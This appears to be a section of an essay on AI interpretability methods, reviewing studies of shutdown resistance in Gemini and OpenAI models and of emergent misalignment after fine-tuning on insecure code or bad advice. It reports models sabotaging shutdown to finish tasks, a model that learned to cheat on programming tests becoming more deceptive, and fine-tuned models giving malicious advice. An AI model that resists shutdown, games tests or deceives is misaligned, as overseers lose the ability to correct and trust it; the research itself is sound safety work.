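A dispute about shutdown shows how much this kind of experiment can settle. Palisade Research, an organization that studies dangerous behavior in AI, had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown command to finish a series of math problems. One possible explanation was a drive to survive. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 Google DeepMind study by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, investigated a similar setup. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to request problems one at a time and submit all its answers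 at the end. When it requested the third problem, it also learned that its next request would shut down the machine, so it could not comply and still submit its answers.

They ran 1,000 episodes of each version and counted a model as compliant only if its very next action was to request another problem:

| What the user told the model | Complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown in advance | 7% |
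| A shutdown may come, and you must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown matters more than anything else | 100% |
| The same, and you will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shut down, but only after submitting the answers | 100% |

Many of the model's other actions were harmless, such as trying to submit its answers early, so the first figure does not mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in 93 percent of episodes. The pattern is hard to explain by a strong survival drive, which should have made the model resist most when it expected to be wiped and should have persisted without the conflict with the math problems. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 episodes of each version they were tested on, including the last three in the table.

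Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not need to examine activations, because they were asking which part of the situation caused the resistance, and they could add or remove that part in the prompt. They got the idea from the model's written reasoning. Whenever the model failed to comply after a warning, it had written that it needed to finish its task or save its progress. Reading this reasoning is still studying the model's output. They then changed the prompt to test whether the stated reason was the real one.

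The clearest instructions both added a statement about priorities and told the model to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes taken no action as a way of accepting a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84 to 100 percent may come from the second change. The version with the shutdown after the task does not have this confound, so it is better evidence that the conflict mattered.

The result also depended on the exact wording. Palisade told models that allowing a shutdown should take priority "over literally any other instruction", and found that OpenAI's reasoning models often still disabled the shutdown script. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's prompts in their own setup, the prompts worked less well than their own. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. It reports that,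 surprisingly, the models were less likely to obey the instruction when it came from the developer's system prompt than from the user.

One commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that the models may well have recognized that avoiding shutdown is useful for their task, and obeyed only because they give explicit instructions more weight. Clearer instructions could then remove the resistance but leave the reasoning behind it. This is a fair point about future models, but it is consistent with the experiment's finding about what caused the resistance in this case. Google DeepMind's team also accept that the models could still have a mild preference for survival, though they think the setup is too sensitive to wording to measure it. An internal intervention might help, but only after someone had found a representation of self-preservation and shown that it is different from a representation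 of finishing the task.

### Emergent misalignment

Research on emergent misalignment is the clearest example in language models of going back and forth between behavior and mechanism. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. In behavioral tests, the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. In a behavioral control, users asked for the same kind of insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class, and the broad misbehavior did not appear.

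The control suggests that the intent behind the code matters, but it doesn't show what changes inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) first reproduced the behavior and showed that training on bad advice about health, law or car repair had the same effect. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

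They then gave 44 test questions to GPT-4o before and after the harmful training and used a sparse autoencoder to compare its activations. Of 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become much more active. They steered the original model with each one and kept the ten that most increased misaligned answers without making more than 10 percent of answers incoherent. They interpreted these ten only after selecting them, by reading the texts that activated them most. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responded to speech by morally questionable characters. Several others responded to sarcasm.

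Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the harmfully trained models give fewer of them. Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned many characters from its original training text, and that rewarding bad advice strengthened the characters who would give it. Those characters also do other harmful things, which would explain why the misbehavior spreads.

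Wang and colleagues could sometimes detect a problem from internal measurements before it appeared in their behavioral test. When only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests, and that version scored zero for misalignment too. Broader behavioral tests then showed that it was more deceptive than a model that had not learned to cheat. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was fairly easy, because they already knew what misbehavior to look for and had questions that brought it out.

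### Replications and disputes

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four models whose weights are public. Their comparison was stricter in one respect. They trained one copy of each model on harmful medical, legal or security answers and another on good answers from the same field. The shift in feature *i* is

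Δᵢ = (average activation in the harmful copy) − (average activation in the good copy)

Suppose that medical training raises a feature for drug names by 0.4 in both copies, and raises a sarcasm feature by 0.3 only in the harmful copy. The shift, which is the difference between the two copies, is then 0 for drug names and 0.3 for sarcasm, so the effect of the subject matter cancels out.

After harmful training, the models gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 percent of the time, while the good copies did so less than 0.5 percent of the time. Steering a single "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in the good copy of Gemma 3 27B raised its rate to 62 percent. Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with 50 random features each, drawn from those that had shifted most. The highest rate each random feature produced averaged 0.2 percent or less, while features chosen for their meaning averaged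 2 to 5 percent. Most of the chosen features had no effect, but the comparison makes it unlikely that just any strong steering would have produced the same misbehavior.

The size of a feature's shift did not predict how well it worked for steering. Some features that induced misalignment when strengthened did not reduce it when weakened in a harmfully trained model. In Gemma 2 9B, weakening one feature that did reduce it lowered the misalignment rate to about 1 percent. This reduction is better evidence about what the training had done than the 62 percent figure, because an experimenter can make a model misbehave in a way that training never used. But strengthening features for safety and for the assistant's normal role was similarly effective, so the persona features are probably only part of the mechanism.

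Vetter and colleagues then used the features to find web pages about villains and domination, and trained models on them. This training did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on questions and answers that an AI had written from the same material did. The behavioral experiment therefore corrected a tempting interpretation of the internal one, that exposure to such characters is enough to cause emergent misalignment.

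A persona feature might also be a by-product of misaligned training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by identifying persona directions before anyone has trained a misaligned version of the model, then intervening on them and on matched random directions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test questions before harmful training could predict its alignment scores afterward. That result is only a correlation, but the activations can't be a by-product of the harmful training because they were recorded before it.

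Other work disputes how coherent and robust the phenomenon is. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They asked the models questions and found that some behaved badly and described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but identified as aligned AI systems. The second group doesn't fit the idea of a single persona well.

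Wang and colleagues had also reported that about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of the misbehavior from a model trained on insecure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw an even faster recovery when they trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. A second round of risky advice did not seem to misalign the model again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

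Rao and colleagues also tracked changes in the weights added during training. An abrupt turn that earlier researchers had linked to the start of misalignment appeared in the first round but not in later ones, although behavior changed in those too. These results count against easy recovery and against one proposed internal sign of misalignment. They don't challenge the steering results, because Rao and colleagues did not test the toxic persona feature. They studied one model in detail, mostly on one kind of advice.

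### When an internal intervention is necessary

In the shutdown study, changing the prompt was enough to distinguish the rival explanations because they predicted different behavior. In emergent misalignment, the toxic persona feature may help produce the harmful answers, or it may be active merely because the model is writing like a villain. Both explanations predict the same answers and the same recordings. If the feature were only a by-product, weakening it should leave the answers much the same, but when Wang and colleagues weakened it, they found fewer misaligned answers. Telling the model to stop acting like a villain would be a weaker test, because it changes the model's instructions as well as its persona.

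Researchers therefore need internal interventions to test whether a particular representation contributes to a behavior, at least when no prompt can change that representation alone. The causal reply is correct for fewer questions than its supporters sometimes claim. Wang and colleagues also had to know the behavior first, because without the 44 questions they could not have told which of the 1,000 features mattered.

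The joint approach seems to work better here than in brains. After Wang and colleagues published in June 2025, other groups repeated the steering on other models, added random controls and tested where the features came from, all in little more than a year. They could restore a model to its earlier state after each experiment, which nobody can do with a mouse. Emergent misalignment also involves one short period of extra training, which changes a model far less than the full training of a commercial model does, so the models before and after it are easy to compare.

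Measuring behavior is now the weakest part. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the questions and the cutoff, and can fail to distinguish a loss of ability from a change in behavior. Vetter and colleagues, for example, counted an answer as misaligned if an AI judge scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. If steering raised the alignment score of every such answer from 29 to 31, the rate would fall to zero while the answers hardly changed. The rate would also fall to zero if steering left the alignment scores alone and lowered coherence to 45, although the model had only become less coherent.
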